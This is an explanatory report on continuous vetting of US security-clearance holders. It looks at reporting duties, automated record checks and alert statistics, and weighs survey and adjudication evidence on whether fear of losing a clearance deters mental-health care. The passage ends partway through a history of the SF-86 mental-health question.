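# Effects of continuous personnel monitoring on workplace trust, help-seeking and research culture

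## What is continuous personnel monitoring, and why might it change behaviour?

Continuous personnel monitoring means checking on employees for as long as they hold a job, not only when they apply for it. Governments do it to people who handle secrets. Aviation and medical regulators do something similar with pilots and doctors, and many other employers log what their staff do on company computers. The purpose is to catch changes that a hiring check cannot foresee, such as unmanageable debt, an arrest or a shift in loyalty.

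The practice may also change how people behave when they have done nothing wrong. Someone who expects the security office to find out may put off seeing a psychologist, keep quiet about a missed loan payment, or drop a research question that would look bad on their record. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful conduct because they fear how a watcher will interpret it. AI companies have reason to care, since their researchers work with models that outsiders would like to steal. But nearly all the evidence comes from soldiers, cleared government workers, pilots, doctors and office staff, and how well it applies to AI researchers depends a good deal on the kind of monitoring those people were under.

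### Three kinds of monitoring

Continuous vetting continually checks a worker's records, such as arrests, credit and travel, instead of reviewing them every few years. Most of those records come from outside the workplace.

Insider-risk monitoring tracks activity on the employer's own systems and premises for signs of theft, leaking or sabotage. GovLoop's *Sorting out Continuous Evaluation, Insider Threats and Cybersecurity*, a blog post for government staff, lists network access, entry to buildings, email traffic and removable storage devices among the things agencies monitor in this way. Someone with a security clearance, a government decision that they may have access to classified information, can be subject to the record checks yet rarely visit a site where anyone monitors the network.

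Productivity monitoring electronically tracks how much or how well people work, using measures such as calls handled, keys pressed and minutes away from the screen, and has little to do with security.

These kinds of monitoring are easy to confuse. The Federation of American Scientists (2015), reporting on a trial of automated record checks on about 100,000 cleared people, described the checks as a central feature of the government's insider-threat programme. That fairly described their purpose, but record checks and insider-threat monitoring use different data, read by different people. Confusing security checks with productivity monitoring is a bigger problem, because most workplace studies are about productivity monitoring and critics of security checks often cite them. A call-centre worker feels the tracking all day and may lose a bonus over it. A cleared engineer may not notice the vetting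 for months, but she could lose her clearance and, with it, every job that requires one. Findings about productivity monitoring are therefore weak evidence about security vetting until someone shows that the same mechanism is at work in both.

### From the hiring check to continuous vetting

Suppose a defence contractor hires an engineer in 2014 for work that requires a Top Secret clearance. She fills in the SF-86, the US questionnaire for national security positions, which covers topics such as her debts, her foreign contacts and, in Section 21, her mental health. Investigators check her answers, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.

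Adjudicators work from 13 criteria, the adjudicative guidelines. The current set dates from June 2017 and appears in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy for the whole government. Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)* lists the first seven as allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances (Guideline F) and alcohol. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* page gives the others as drugs, psychological conditions (Guideline I), criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations, and its *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) sets out what officials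 call the whole-person concept. Adjudicators weigh all the reliable information, favourable and unfavourable, and reach one judgment rather than scoring each criterion separately. The same criteria apply to getting and keeping a clearance, so adjudicators weigh anything that turns up later in the same way.

Under the old system, DCSA checked criminal histories and credit reports once every five years for Top Secret clearances and once every ten for Secret, according to The Hill. Between checks, the government relied largely on what the engineer and her colleagues chose to report.

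By October 2021 the Defense Department had put all its clearance holders, about four million people, into continuous vetting. The engineer did not have to sign anything new because her signature on the SF-86 already authorised the checks, according to ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). ("Continuous evaluation" was the earlier name for the automated record searches that now form the core of continuous vetting.) She may opt out, but her agency then cannot confirm that she remains eligible.

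ODNI names seven categories of record that the system searches:

- clearance eligibility
- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit reports
- commercial public records

According to the job site ClearanceJobs, an early version of the software, called Mirador, compared each person's identifying details with Homeland Security watchlists and travel data, credit reports, reports to the Treasury's financial-crimes office, and police sources. In February 2026, DCSA began extending the Rap Back service to contractors generally. Through this service, the FBI passes on new entries in a person's criminal record (DCSA, 2026).

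The software uses fixed rules to identify relevant findings and issue alerts. In the U.S. Coast Guard, whose own security centre receives the alerts about its personnel, an arrest triggers an alert and an unusual bank transaction may do so. Staff first assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing (DCSA, 2022). Investigators and adjudicators then gather facts, including mitigating ones, and adjudicators decide whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, officials sometimes work with the person to fix the problem before it grows. ODNI's policy forbids action on an alert alone. Investigators must make a reasonable effort to confirm that the record belongs to the right person, and someone must review it against the guidelines. DCSA is also trying AI on very small decisions that then go up to a human, according to an agency official quoted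 in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an analysis on a job board for cleared workers, puts the rate in late 2025 at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, counting only matters that nobody had already reported. At that rate, an employer with 1,000 cleared staff would see about 45 alerts a year, though one person can set off several. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports a much higher count at the Department of Homeland Security, which handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, took 13 days on average to review them, and classed 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. The department must be using a looser definition of an alert than DCSA does, because DCSA's quarterly totals, in the Performance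 Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), have stayed below 180,000. A low-risk alert may be an accurate record of something minor, so the 92% is not a measure of false alarms, meaning alerts about people who have done nothing wrong and pose no threat. None of these figures gives the share of false alarms, which is what an innocent employee would most want to know.

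An alert can harm an employee even when it is eventually resolved in their favour. The number of alerts waiting for DCSA to investigate and resolve rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. In September LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve contractors' own security officers in the process. DCSA said it has had trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts.

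Periodic reviews have now almost ended. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the body of senior officials that oversees the reform, records 7,716 reinvestigations scheduled in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of that quarter, DCSA stopped offering them, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting covered 78% of the whole vetted federal workforce. According to GAO (2025), the congressional audit office, the council reports that all national security staff are enrolled. The shortfall is among people in "public trust" posts, who could damage confidence in the government but do not work on national security. Only 54% of them were enrolled, months after the deadline for enrolling them all. Low-risk staff come next, and the council aims to cover everyone by September 2028. About 948,000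 of those enrolled, roughly a quarter, work for private contractors, and they are the group in this system most similar to the staff of an AI company.

Our engineer must still fill in a questionnaire. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires contractor staff in continuous vetting to submit an updated one every five years, whatever their clearance level. Her interval is the same as it was under periodic review, but a colleague with a Secret clearance would have answered the questions every ten years and now answers them every five.

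### What she must report, and what others must report about her

Automated searches supplement a duty to report. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, in force since June 2017, lists the events that people with clearances must report to their agency, beforehand where possible and otherwise as soon as they can. Agencies used to learn of many of these events only at the next review. The FAA's *Important Information for Security Clearance Holders* told its staff that they must now report them as they occur. People with higher levels of access must report more kinds of events, as this selection shows.

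| Event | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel (normally needs approval first) | Report | Report |
| Close continuing ties with a foreign national | Report | Report |
| Arrest | Report | Report |
| Bankruptcy, or any debt more than 120 days late | Report | Report |
| Treatment for alcohol or drug use | Report | Report |
| Garnishment, or a windfall of $10,000 or more | Not listed | Report |
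| Marriage, or a new live-in partner | Not listed | Report |
| Foreign bank account, property or business | Not listed | Report |
| Ordinary counselling or therapy | Not listed | Not listed |

A person can lose the clearance just for failing to report. Agencies may add their own requirements, and ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) include a separate appendix on reporting, so a worker who has read only the 2017 directive may not know everything her employer expects.

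Cleared staff must also tell their agency about colleagues' excessive debts or unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, drug misuse and criminal conduct. They must report a colleague's apparent mental-health problem only if there is reason to think it may affect that person's ability to protect classified information. They must also report any other activity that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility. A cautious co-worker could read this last requirement very broadly, and the colleague who might be reported is likely to know that.

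### Does anyone search her medical records?

The automated checks, at least, apparently do not include treatment records. This is an inference from ODNI's seven categories, none of which is medical, as ODNI does not explicitly exclude treatment records. DCSA's accounts of the process support the inference, since they mention criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, but no health data.

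Health information enters the file by other routes. Section 21 of the questionnaire covers such things as particular diagnoses and hospital stays. Between questionnaires, DCSA (2024) tells people who already hold clearances to report a legal finding of mental incompetence, court-ordered care, in-patient care, certain diagnoses that may impair judgment or reliability, and any condition that they themselves think could affect their judgment. A few sessions with a counsellor after a bereavement would not ordinarily fall under any of these. The last item is harder to apply, since an anxious person has to decide whether their anxiety is serious enough to report. Health information can also come from colleagues' reports, or from follow-up on an alert about something else. Questions about a drunk-driving arrest, for example, could easily lead to questions about treatment.

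Once a concern is on file, investigators can contact the clinician. DCSA says they may ask for a professional opinion, a summary of the medical records or copies of them, and may in some cases ask the person to see a government-approved evaluator. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs, told applicants to expect investigators to contact the clinician after any "yes" in Section 21. He added that a clinician's guarded answer can cause an otherwise good application to fail. A worker therefore has reason to believe that an investigator might one day call her therapist, though her employer is probably not searching through her therapy notes.

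### The decision to seek help

Suppose the engineer is sleeping badly and wonders whether to see a psychologist. Help-seeking of this kind, which also includes going to a financial adviser or a manager about a personal problem, can be set out as a comparison. Let *B* be the benefit she expects from going, *L* the loss if she lost her job over it, and *p* the chance, as she sees it, that this would happen. She goes if

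*B* > *p* × *L*

or, put another way, if *p* is smaller than *B*/*L*. With invented numbers, let *B* be 10 and *L* be 400 in whatever unit she likes. The threshold is then 10/400, or 2.5%. If she thinks the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 20 and she stays at home. Suppose that the true chance is one in a thousand. The expected loss is really 0.4, going would leave her better off by 9.6, and she still stays at home, because she acts on the chance she perceives. DCSA reports that between 2012 and 2023 it denied or revoked no clearance solely because a person had sought mental-health treatment. That may well be true and still change nothing for someone who has not heard it or does not believe it.

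This result depends mostly on *L* being large. For an office worker who could find a similar job within weeks, *L* might be 50, and she would go whenever she thought the risk was below 20%.

*p* is the chance that the security office learns of the visit multiplied by the chance that she loses her job if it does. If she puts the first at 50% and the second at 10%, *p* is 5% and she stays away. If she becomes convinced that nobody searches treatment records and lowers the first to 10%, *p* drops to 1% and she goes, although her view of the adjudicators has not changed. Rumours can also affect the first estimate. When the Defense Department announced full enrolment in 2021, a Reddit thread warned that one wrong post on social media could now get people fired, and ClearanceJobs' *Social Media Not a Part of DoD's Current Continuous Vetting Program* (2021) had to explain that the programme did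 not look at social media. The rumour was wrong about the automated checks, but it had some basis, since a different directive lets investigators collect public posts during a background investigation. A reader who half remembers that will overestimate the chance of discovery and be hard to persuade otherwise.

The simple comparison leaves out some downsides. An engineer who has seen colleagues stuck for months behind an unresolved alert may expect a health report to stall her next transfer in the same way. If she gives that a 10% chance and puts the loss at 50, her expected loss is 5. Subtracting this from the benefit lowers the threshold for *p* from 2.5% to 1.25%.

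It also leaves out the risk of doing nothing, which is a good argument on the officials' side. An untreated condition can get worse and begin to show at work, and DCSA counts failing to seek needed treatment as a security concern in its own right. The engineer should therefore consider the difference between the two risks. If she has a 1% chance of losing her job with treatment and a 3% chance without it, treatment reduces her expected loss by 8, on top of the benefit of 10, and she should seek it even if she cares only about her career. This argument works only on people who can see the risk of going untreated, and someone in the early weeks of a depression may not think she is ill enough to face that risk.

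People do not multiply probabilities before they call a clinic, and they tend to give a small chance of disaster more weight than this calculation does. The comparison is still useful for interpreting studies. A survey of fear measures *p* and a count of revocations measures the true risk, but neither shows how many people avoided the clinic.

### Ways in which monitoring could help

Constant checks can signal distrust, and people who feel distrusted may put in less effort, volunteer less or leave. But other mechanisms have the opposite effect, so reasoning alone cannot settle whether monitoring does harm on balance.

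The most obvious way continuous monitoring might change behaviour is through deterrence. Under periodic review, a clearance holder who started selling documents just after a check knew roughly how long he had until the next. Continuous vetting removes that predictable gap.

Problems also come to light sooner under continuous vetting. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) recounts a case that DCSA's director liked to cite, in which the system flagged an employee with an outstanding arrest warrant for attempted murder and assault. The alert came five and a half years before the next review. One case chosen by the head of the agency proves little about typical alerts. The job-board article *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* repeats a broader Defense Department figure that potentially adverse information now comes to light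 about three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders. Earlier detection can be kinder to the employee if, for example, a debt is still small enough to resolve. An official quoted by Joint Base San Antonio said that people who take a concern to their security manager would most likely get some form of help, and that her office would rather hear from the person before the system raises an alert.

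Monitoring may also reassure colleagues. People who share a vault or a codebase depend on one another's honesty, and routine checks on everyone can spare them from wondering whether to trust a colleague who has started working late.

These mechanisms affect behaviour differently depending on the kind of trouble. An arrest or a defaulted loan will probably turn up in one of the searched databases. Continuous vetting therefore gives the engineer a new reason to report it, since hiding it would gain her little and add concealment to the original problem. But if she avoids counselling she needs, no database will show it, she will have nothing to report, and the alert counts will be the same as if she had been well.

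## Do people with security clearances avoid mental-health care for fear of losing them?

Some people with security clearances say they avoid mental-health care for fear of losing them. It is much less certain how many do, because researchers have mostly had to rely on asking people what deters them. Most of those asked were troops, many of whom may never have held a clearance. Official figures, which cover the cleared defence workforce more broadly, show that few people lose a clearance over a psychological condition, but they leave out several other things an employee might reasonably fear.

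### What troops say keeps them away

RAND's *Invisible Wounds* (2008) surveyed 1,965 people who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, nearly all reached by dialling random telephone numbers. Interviewers read out a list of obstacles and asked which would make it difficult to get help for an emotional or personal problem. People could say yes to as many as they liked. Of the 752 with at least mild symptoms of depression or post-traumatic stress, 43.6% said yes to "I could be denied a security clearance in the future". The same percentage said that getting help could harm their career.

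The question was hypothetical and concerned a clearance the person might want one day. RAND reports the sample's rank, service and duty status but not whether anyone held a clearance, and nearly half of the population the sample represents had already left the military. A yes from a former corporal with no plans to apply for cleared work is weak evidence about our engineer.

*Mental Health and Help-Seeking in the U.S. Military* (Ho, Hesse and colleagues, 2018), written for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, used a 2016 web survey completed by 14,088 active-duty troops. Among those who had thought about or attempted suicide since joining, 43.3% had not talked to anyone about it, not even a spouse or a friend. Most of these people, 30.4% of the whole group, had never considered talking to anyone. Their most common reason was fear for their career, at 58.0%, while 41.9%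 were concerned about their clearance. Roughly one in eight of everyone who had thought about or attempted suicide (41.9% of 30.4%, or about 13%) had therefore never considered talking to anyone and gave their clearance as a reason.

| Reason | Returned troops with possible need for care (2008) | Troops who never considered telling anyone about suicidal thoughts (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to career | 43.6% | 58.0% |
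| Effect on a security clearance | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| Colleagues would have less confidence in me | 38.4% | 45.6% |
| I would think less of myself | 29.1% | 51.0% |
| Treatment would not stay confidential | 29.0% | 42.7% |
| Side effects of medication | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| Cost | 23.1% | 4.3% |
| Not knowing where to get help | 15.9% | 5.1% |

In both surveys, people who ticked worry about their clearance could also tick worries about career, pride and confidentiality, so removing the clearance worry alone might have changed few of their decisions.

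The Defense Department also runs a regular survey of health behaviour, which RAND's *2018 Department of Defense Health Related Behaviors Survey (HRBS)* (2021) describes as its flagship survey of troops' health and well-being. *Barriers to Care* (2021), a Psychological Health Center of Excellence fact sheet based on an earlier round, reports that 24% of troops with mental-health symptoms did not seek treatment because they thought it would affect their clearance. Surveys often ask such questions only of people who went without care, however, and if this one did, the share of everyone with symptoms would be lower than 24%.

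Career fears are also common outside the American system. In a study of the British armed forces, *The stigma of mental health problems and other barriers to care*, 47.3% of respondents agreed that getting help would harm their career, and 73.2% thought members of their unit might have less confidence in them. This suggests that much of the fear would remain without the American clearance questionnaire, although Britain's own security vetting may explain some of the fear in this study.

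The fear that seeking mental-health care will harm a military career also has some basis. According to GAO's *Human Capital* (2016), about 37% of active-duty troops in 2011 thought that seeking care through the military would probably or definitely damage a person's career. A 2014 RAND study identified 203 Defense Department policies that might contribute to stigma. One Army policy, for example, required recruiters to have no record of "emotional or mental instability", without defining the term. A later review of more than 400 policies found potentially stigmatising language in 264. Ho and colleagues concluded that troops' career worries often reflect real consequences. These policies mostly govern postings and duties, so a soldier can believe what DCSA says about clearances and still have reason to avoid care.

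### What applicants and clearance holders say

The evidence on civilians comes mainly from a small survey by Leidos, a large defence contractor that hires cleared staff. Leidos questioned 300 people online between 31 March and 13 April 2023, according to Edwards's *Leidos Releases Study on Mental Health Stigma, Mistrust in Security Clearance Process*. They were aged 18 to 45 and interested in applying within three years for a job that requires a clearance. Leidos's opinion article in Defense One, *Get mental health stigmas out of the clearance process*, reports that 15% said they had avoided treatment for conditions such as depression or anxiety because they worried about having to report it.

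The 15% is about 45 of the 300 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because it came from an online survey of people who said they might apply for a job. ClearanceJobs reports from the same study that 35% had experienced mental-health issues and 31% had sought treatment. If these are shares of all 300, most people with a problem got treatment at some point, and many of the 15% may have delayed care or skipped it once rather than never received it.

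The respondents seem to have distrusted the process more than they minded disclosing their mental-health history. Edwards reports that 89% were comfortable disclosing it (Federal News Network gives 92%), but 63% were somewhat or very concerned about its role in the investigation. 48% thought that current mental-health issues would hurt an applicant's chances, compared with 46% who thought the same of having worked for a foreign government.

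There is little evidence about people who already hold clearances, the group that matters most here. Leidos interviewed 16 current and former holders, and FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process* reports that holders also said they had avoided help, but gives no number. ClearanceJobs' *Mental Health & Security Clearances*, a guide for cleared workers, warns that many worry unnecessarily and go without treatment, but it contains no survey of them. GAO found that none of the Defense Department's surveys measured what its deployed civilians thought about mental-health care. A CIA official said in September 2023 that the agency had held some initial focus groups and was looking at survey tools to measure well-being, but no survey of intelligence officers on this question appears to have been published since.

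### What happens to people with psychological concerns on file

The sheet that DCSA issued in April 2024 prints four numbers: 7,707,459, 142,336, 1,165 and 178. DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025) explains what they count:

- Adjudicators took about 7.7 million actions between 2012 and 2023.
- About 142,000 of those actions involved concerns under Guideline I, the criterion for psychological conditions.
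- In 1,165 cases, adjudicators denied or revoked a clearance over a psychological concern together with at least one other concern, such as alcohol or debt.
- In 178 cases, people received a statement of reasons or a letter of determination that cited Guideline I alone.

A statement of reasons explains why adjudicators intend to deny or revoke a person's clearance, and the person can respond. The number of people who ultimately lost a clearance on psychological grounds alone may therefore be below 178.

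Officials usually divide the 178 cases by all 7.7 million actions, which gives a rate of about 0.002%, or one in 43,000. But most of those actions concerned people with no psychological issue on file, so the rate is a poor guide for someone who has one. A better denominator for that person is the 142,336 actions that did involve a psychological issue. On that basis, adjudicators ruled against one in 800 (0.125%) on psychological grounds alone. Adding the 1,165 cases that also involved other issues gives 1,343, or one in 106 (0.94%). This second rate overstates the risk from the condition itself, since some of those people would have lost their clearances over drinking or debt anyway.

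Older figures also show small risks. Kennedy, a Navy captain who directed the Defense Department's Deployment Health Clinical Center, reported that between 2006 and 2012 one in 35,000 people seeking or keeping a clearance was turned down after answering "yes" to the mental-health question. Of the 85,000 denials and revocations in those years, 145 were for mental-health reasons. Military Times, using DCSA data, found that in each year from 2019 to 2023, finances ranked first among the 13 guidelines that adjudicators cited against service members, and psychological conditions ranked seventh or eighth.

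The U.S. Army's *Information on Question 21*, written for an older version of the form, puts the share of people with psychological concerns who got or kept their eligibility at 99.98%. That implies a loss of one in 5,000, far fewer than DCSA's one in 106. The Army may have counted only the cases with no other concern, which would bring its figure close to the earliest of DCSA's own counts:

| Period | All actions | With a psychological concern | Adverse outcome on that ground alone | Rate among those with a concern |
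|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 2,361,717 | 46,985 | 12 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 2012–2020 | 5.4 million | 97,000 | 62 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2012–2023 | 7,707,459 | 142,336 | 178 | 1 in 800 |

The first row comes from DCSA's *Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2020) and the second from a 2022 DCSA press release. The roughly fivefold increase in risk between them is probably not real. The total number of actions more than doubled when DCSA extended the period by only two years, so it must have changed what it was counting. The last row also includes statements of reasons, while DCSA described the earlier counts as denials and revocations. The table therefore does not establish a trend, and none of its rates is reliable enough to quote to three decimal places.

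Some official sheets also contain arithmetic errors. The Psychological Health Center of Excellence gives 145 out of 85,000 as 0.002%, when it is 0.17%. DCSA's 2020 sheet gives the share of all actions as ten times its true value.

### Setting the fear against the record

These rates can be applied to the engineer's decision about whether to see a psychologist. With a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 400, she should go as long as her chance of losing her job over it is below 2.5%. Even if she is certain that the security office will find out, her expected loss is 0.5 at the rate of one in 800 and 3.8 at one in 106, both well below the benefit. On these numbers, staying at home would make sense only if the risk were at least 20 times the first rate, or more than twice the second.

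Her own risk is probably lower still. The 142,336 cases include people with psychotic disorders and people who refused treatment, and DCSA says that those who were denied or lost clearances had generally failed to seek or follow treatment. But the rates are per action, so someone with a lasting condition who came up for a decision four times would face a total risk of about 0.5% at the lower rate, which is still no reason to avoid care.

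The fear looks exaggerated, but it is unclear by how much, because the surveys measure how many people worry and not how likely they think they are to lose a clearance. Of the 48% of Leidos's respondents who said that a current condition would hurt someone's chances, some may have meant a near-certain refusal, while others may have meant, correctly, a slightly longer investigation.

DCSA often offers the reassurance that nobody lost a clearance solely for seeking care. This is less informative than it sounds because, according to the Army's page, counselling is not in itself a reason to deny or revoke a clearance under Executive Order 12968. Adjudicators who follow the rules will therefore always cite something else, such as a diagnosis or a failure to take medication. A worried employee is more likely to want to know what happens if treatment brings such a thing to light, and the one-in-800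 figure is a much better guide to that than the absence of cases based solely on seeking care.

Many employees will not have heard either number, and the security officer they ask may not know them either. At a webinar in January 2022, DCSA polled the audience on whether some psychological conditions automatically disqualify a person from holding a clearance. Three-quarters said yes, which is wrong. The audience apparently included security managers, since another question was about what they should do when an employee reports a hospital stay. DCSA acknowledges that some security managers wrongly believe a person can lose their clearance for getting treatment. An employee who asks her security officer could therefore come away more frightened.

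### What the denial counts leave out

In *Before you seek any treatment for mental health read this*, an anonymous post on a forum for cleared workers, the writer describes seeking treatment for depression, as the annual training recommended, and then spending a year without access to classified work while waiting for a decision. The writer expected a favourable decision, but was harmed by the wait, by being of no use to the organisation and by having to justify the treatment. A self-identified background investigator replied that he had gone without treatment because of the trouble it would cause for his clearance.

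Nobody can check either account, and two forum posts can't show how common such cases are. But the writer is right that official statistics on denials and revocations would miss this case, which will count as a success if the adjudicators eventually rule in the writer's favour.

The procedure makes delays like this plausible. According to ClearanceJobs' guide, a "yes" to the mental-health question generally leads to no further inquiry if the clinician reports no condition that could impair judgment or reliability. Otherwise, the person may be asked for treatment details and then have to undergo a psychiatric evaluation. A clearance lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs adds that few cases reach a preliminary denial and that many of those can still be won, though this takes some time and money. Kennedy stresses that people are rarely denied a clearance or lose one this way, but concedes that some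 may avoid care to escape this scrutiny.

Suppose a delay left the engineer without access for a year, and she counted that as a loss of 100, a quarter of the loss from losing her job. After subtracting the expected loss of 0.5, she has a benefit of 9.5 left, so a 9.5% chance of such a year would cancel it out. The official sheets do not show whether the true chance is nearer 10% or 0.1%, and that could determine whether someone who believes DCSA's figures on denials seeks care.

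The counts also do not show how often an agency suspended someone's access during a review or refused an applicant an interim clearance, which gives provisional access during the full investigation. Nor do they show how often a manager may have quietly given a sensitive assignment to somebody else. DCSA's total includes cases that ended in "loss of jurisdiction", which happens when the person no longer has a job that needs the clearance. If a contractor let an employee go halfway through a long review, the case would be recorded this way and not as a denial.

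The rates exclude people who avoided treatment or never applied, which could bias the results in either direction. The true risk is even lower than one in 800 if most of these people have mild anxiety and would have passed easily, but higher if people with serious conditions are the most likely to avoid treatment or not apply.

### Does the fear change what people do?

People don't always know why they avoid care, and "It would hurt my clearance" is a more comfortable explanation than embarrassment or not wanting to stop drinking. A better test than asking for their reasons is whether the people most afraid of losing their clearance get less help.

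At first sight, RAND's results suggest that they do not. About 53% of the returned troops with probable depression or post-traumatic stress had seen a professional about such problems in the past year, about the same share as in the general population, where few people have a clearance to lose. The US National Institutes of Health, as quoted by DCSA, similarly reports that just over half of all adults with a mental illness receive treatment. Use of counselling is often low in ordinary workplaces too. Defense One's *Too Many National-Security Workers Shun Mental-Health Care, Leaders Say* (2022) cites a finding that only 3.5% of employees use their employer's assistance programme in a given year, although many of the rest presumably did not need it.

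The troops did not use mental-health care more than civilians, even though cost and other practical obstacles generally bothered them less. This is consistent with something else holding them back, and fear for their careers is an obvious candidate. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the cause was concern about clearances or the military's general attitude to weakness.

Ho and colleagues compared troops who had talked to someone about suicidal thoughts with those who had not. The survey asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 5, that fear of career damage keeps those who need care from seeking it. Each additional point was associated with 23% higher odds of having considered talking to someone but not done so, and 18% higher odds of never having considered it. Both estimates are uncertain, with the lower end of the plausible range at or near no effect. Those who had talked to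 someone also tended to agree with the statement, averaging 3.73, compared with 4.06 and 3.93 in the two groups that had not. Only 23% of those invited took part, and because they were surveyed only once, some may have adopted the belief after deciding not to talk to anyone.

The same survey suggests that fear affects both whether people seek help and where they go. Among troops who considered talking to someone but did not, 40.9% would have chosen a civilian clinician, the most common choice. Of those who did talk to someone, only 20.1% had gone to a civilian mental-health professional, while 52.9% had seen a military provider. Some lawyers encourage the preference for civilian clinicians. One told Military Times that clearance holders in treatment should get their own assessment, because "government doctors work for the government". People who follow this advice still get care, but a study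 that counted only visits to military clinics would classify them as having avoided it.

The nearest thing to direct evidence of behaviour is research cited in *Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact*, a study of US Marines. Service members were less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts in a risk assessment when they knew that their answers could lead to a referral to a mental-health provider. They changed what they revealed according to who might act on it, as a chilling effect requires. However, the consequence they faced was a referral, and the research did not involve a clearance.

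Earlier studies have produced inconsistent results on whether stigma reduces treatment-seeking, according to *Mental Health Stigma and Its Effects on Treatment-Related Outcomes* (Cerully, Acosta and Sloan, 2018). However, a military psychologist quoted in the Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* says that higher stigma seems to make people less willing to seek care. It is also unclear whether the fear has declined. GAO found that the military's surveys used methods too different to reveal a trend, and RAND (2016) also called for better measures.

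Fear of losing a clearance probably deters some people from seeking care, since many volunteer it as a reason, and 15% of prospective applicants is a believable figure. But no study has isolated how many cleared employees would have gone to a clinic without that fear. The Leidos percentage should not be applied to the millions of people who already hold clearances.

### Would continuous vetting ease the fear?

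Almost all of this evidence concerns the clearance itself or the application form. RAND's interviews took place more than a decade before the Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in continuous vetting, and Leidos asked applicants about the investigation they would face before getting a clearance. None of these surveys asked whether ongoing checks made people more or less willing to get help.

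After its survey, Leidos convened a roundtable of current and retired government leaders, who argued that the system should keep moving from periodic reviews towards continuous evaluation. They said the government could then act promptly and offer support before a mental-health concern became a security concern. DCSA's chief psychologist, Michael Priester, argued much the same in 2022. If early help kept more people in their jobs, their colleagues might in time stop associating treatment with losing a clearance.

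The automated checks apparently do not include medical records, so they can detect some consequences of going without care but not the need for it. Priester gave the examples of a person with untreated bipolar disorder who overspends during a manic episode, and a depressed person who drinks instead of seeking treatment and is caught driving drunk. A sympathetic security office could use an alert about the debt or the arrest to offer help, but by then the person has already gone without care and has a financial or criminal problem as well.

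Some accounts of the Leidos report describe a different proposal, to continuously evaluate the workforce's mental-health needs. That would mean regularly asking people how they are, which the present system does not do. It might catch problems early if only a clinician saw the answers. Research on disclosing suicidal thoughts suggests that if the security office could also see them, the people in most trouble would be among those with a reason to say they were fine.

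Continuous vetting could also increase the fear. Under the old system, someone with a Secret clearance might have had years to recover from a bad spell before the next review. Now she may expect any report or alert to reopen her case at once. No public data appear to test whether this effect outweighs the benefit of early help. The Defense Department could have compared clinic visits among people it enrolled earlier and later, provided the groups were otherwise similar and it also counted visits to civilian clinicians.

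## What did the clearance rules change, and did more people seek care?

The US government has rewritten the mental-health question on the SF-86, its security clearance form, several times, partly so that people with clearances would stop avoiding treatment. The biggest change came in 2016. Until then, applicants had to say whether they had consulted anyone about their mental health. Since then, the questions have covered court rulings, hospital stays, certain diagnoses and impaired judgment, and most people who see a therapist can truthfully answer "no" to all of them. There appears to be no published study showing whether more people now seek care.

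### How the question changed

The Defense Department's 1964 personal-history form had no question about mental health, according to retired investigator William Henderson's history for ClearanceJobs. In 1981 the department began asking whether people had ever been patients in a mental institution, and from 1990 it asked about any treatment or counselling they had ever had. Pellerin, in *Revised security question helps sexual assault victims*, reports that an official counted about ten changes to the question since the 1950s, so other government forms probably covered the subject earlier.

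The 1995 SF-86 limited its mental-health question to the previous seven years, but people still had to report consulting any mental-health professional in that time. Those whose only counselling was for marriage, family or grief, and was not related to violence by them, had to answer "yes" but could leave out the details.

A hypothetical analyst chose to see a psychologist and took medication for depression. He finished treatment three years before filling in the form, has never stayed in a psychiatric hospital, and does his job well.

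| Version | What people had to report | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Nothing | None needed |
| 1981 | Ever being a patient in a mental institution | No |
| 1990 | Any treatment or counselling, ever | Yes |
| 1995 | Any consultation in the past seven years | Yes |
| 2008 | The same, except marital, family, grief and combat-related counselling | Yes |
| 2010 | The same, plus inpatient care and findings of incompetence | Yes |
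| 2013 | The same, except counselling after a sexual assault | Yes |
| 2016 | Court findings and orders, hospital stays, seven diagnoses, impaired judgment | No |

The 2008 and 2013 exemptions to the security clearance question on mental health did not help everyone who sought counselling. Baker reports in *Security clearance question on mental health changed* that officials introduced the first exemption because surveys showed troops feared that answering "yes" could cost them their clearance. From April 2008, people could answer "no" if their counselling was strictly about marriage, family or grief, or strictly about adjusting after combat. *Standard Form 86, Question 21* (2008) did not exempt court-ordered counselling or anything related to violence by the applicant. A soldier who became depressed some months after coming home had to decide whether his trouble was "strictly" about combat,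 and a cautious one would have answered "yes".

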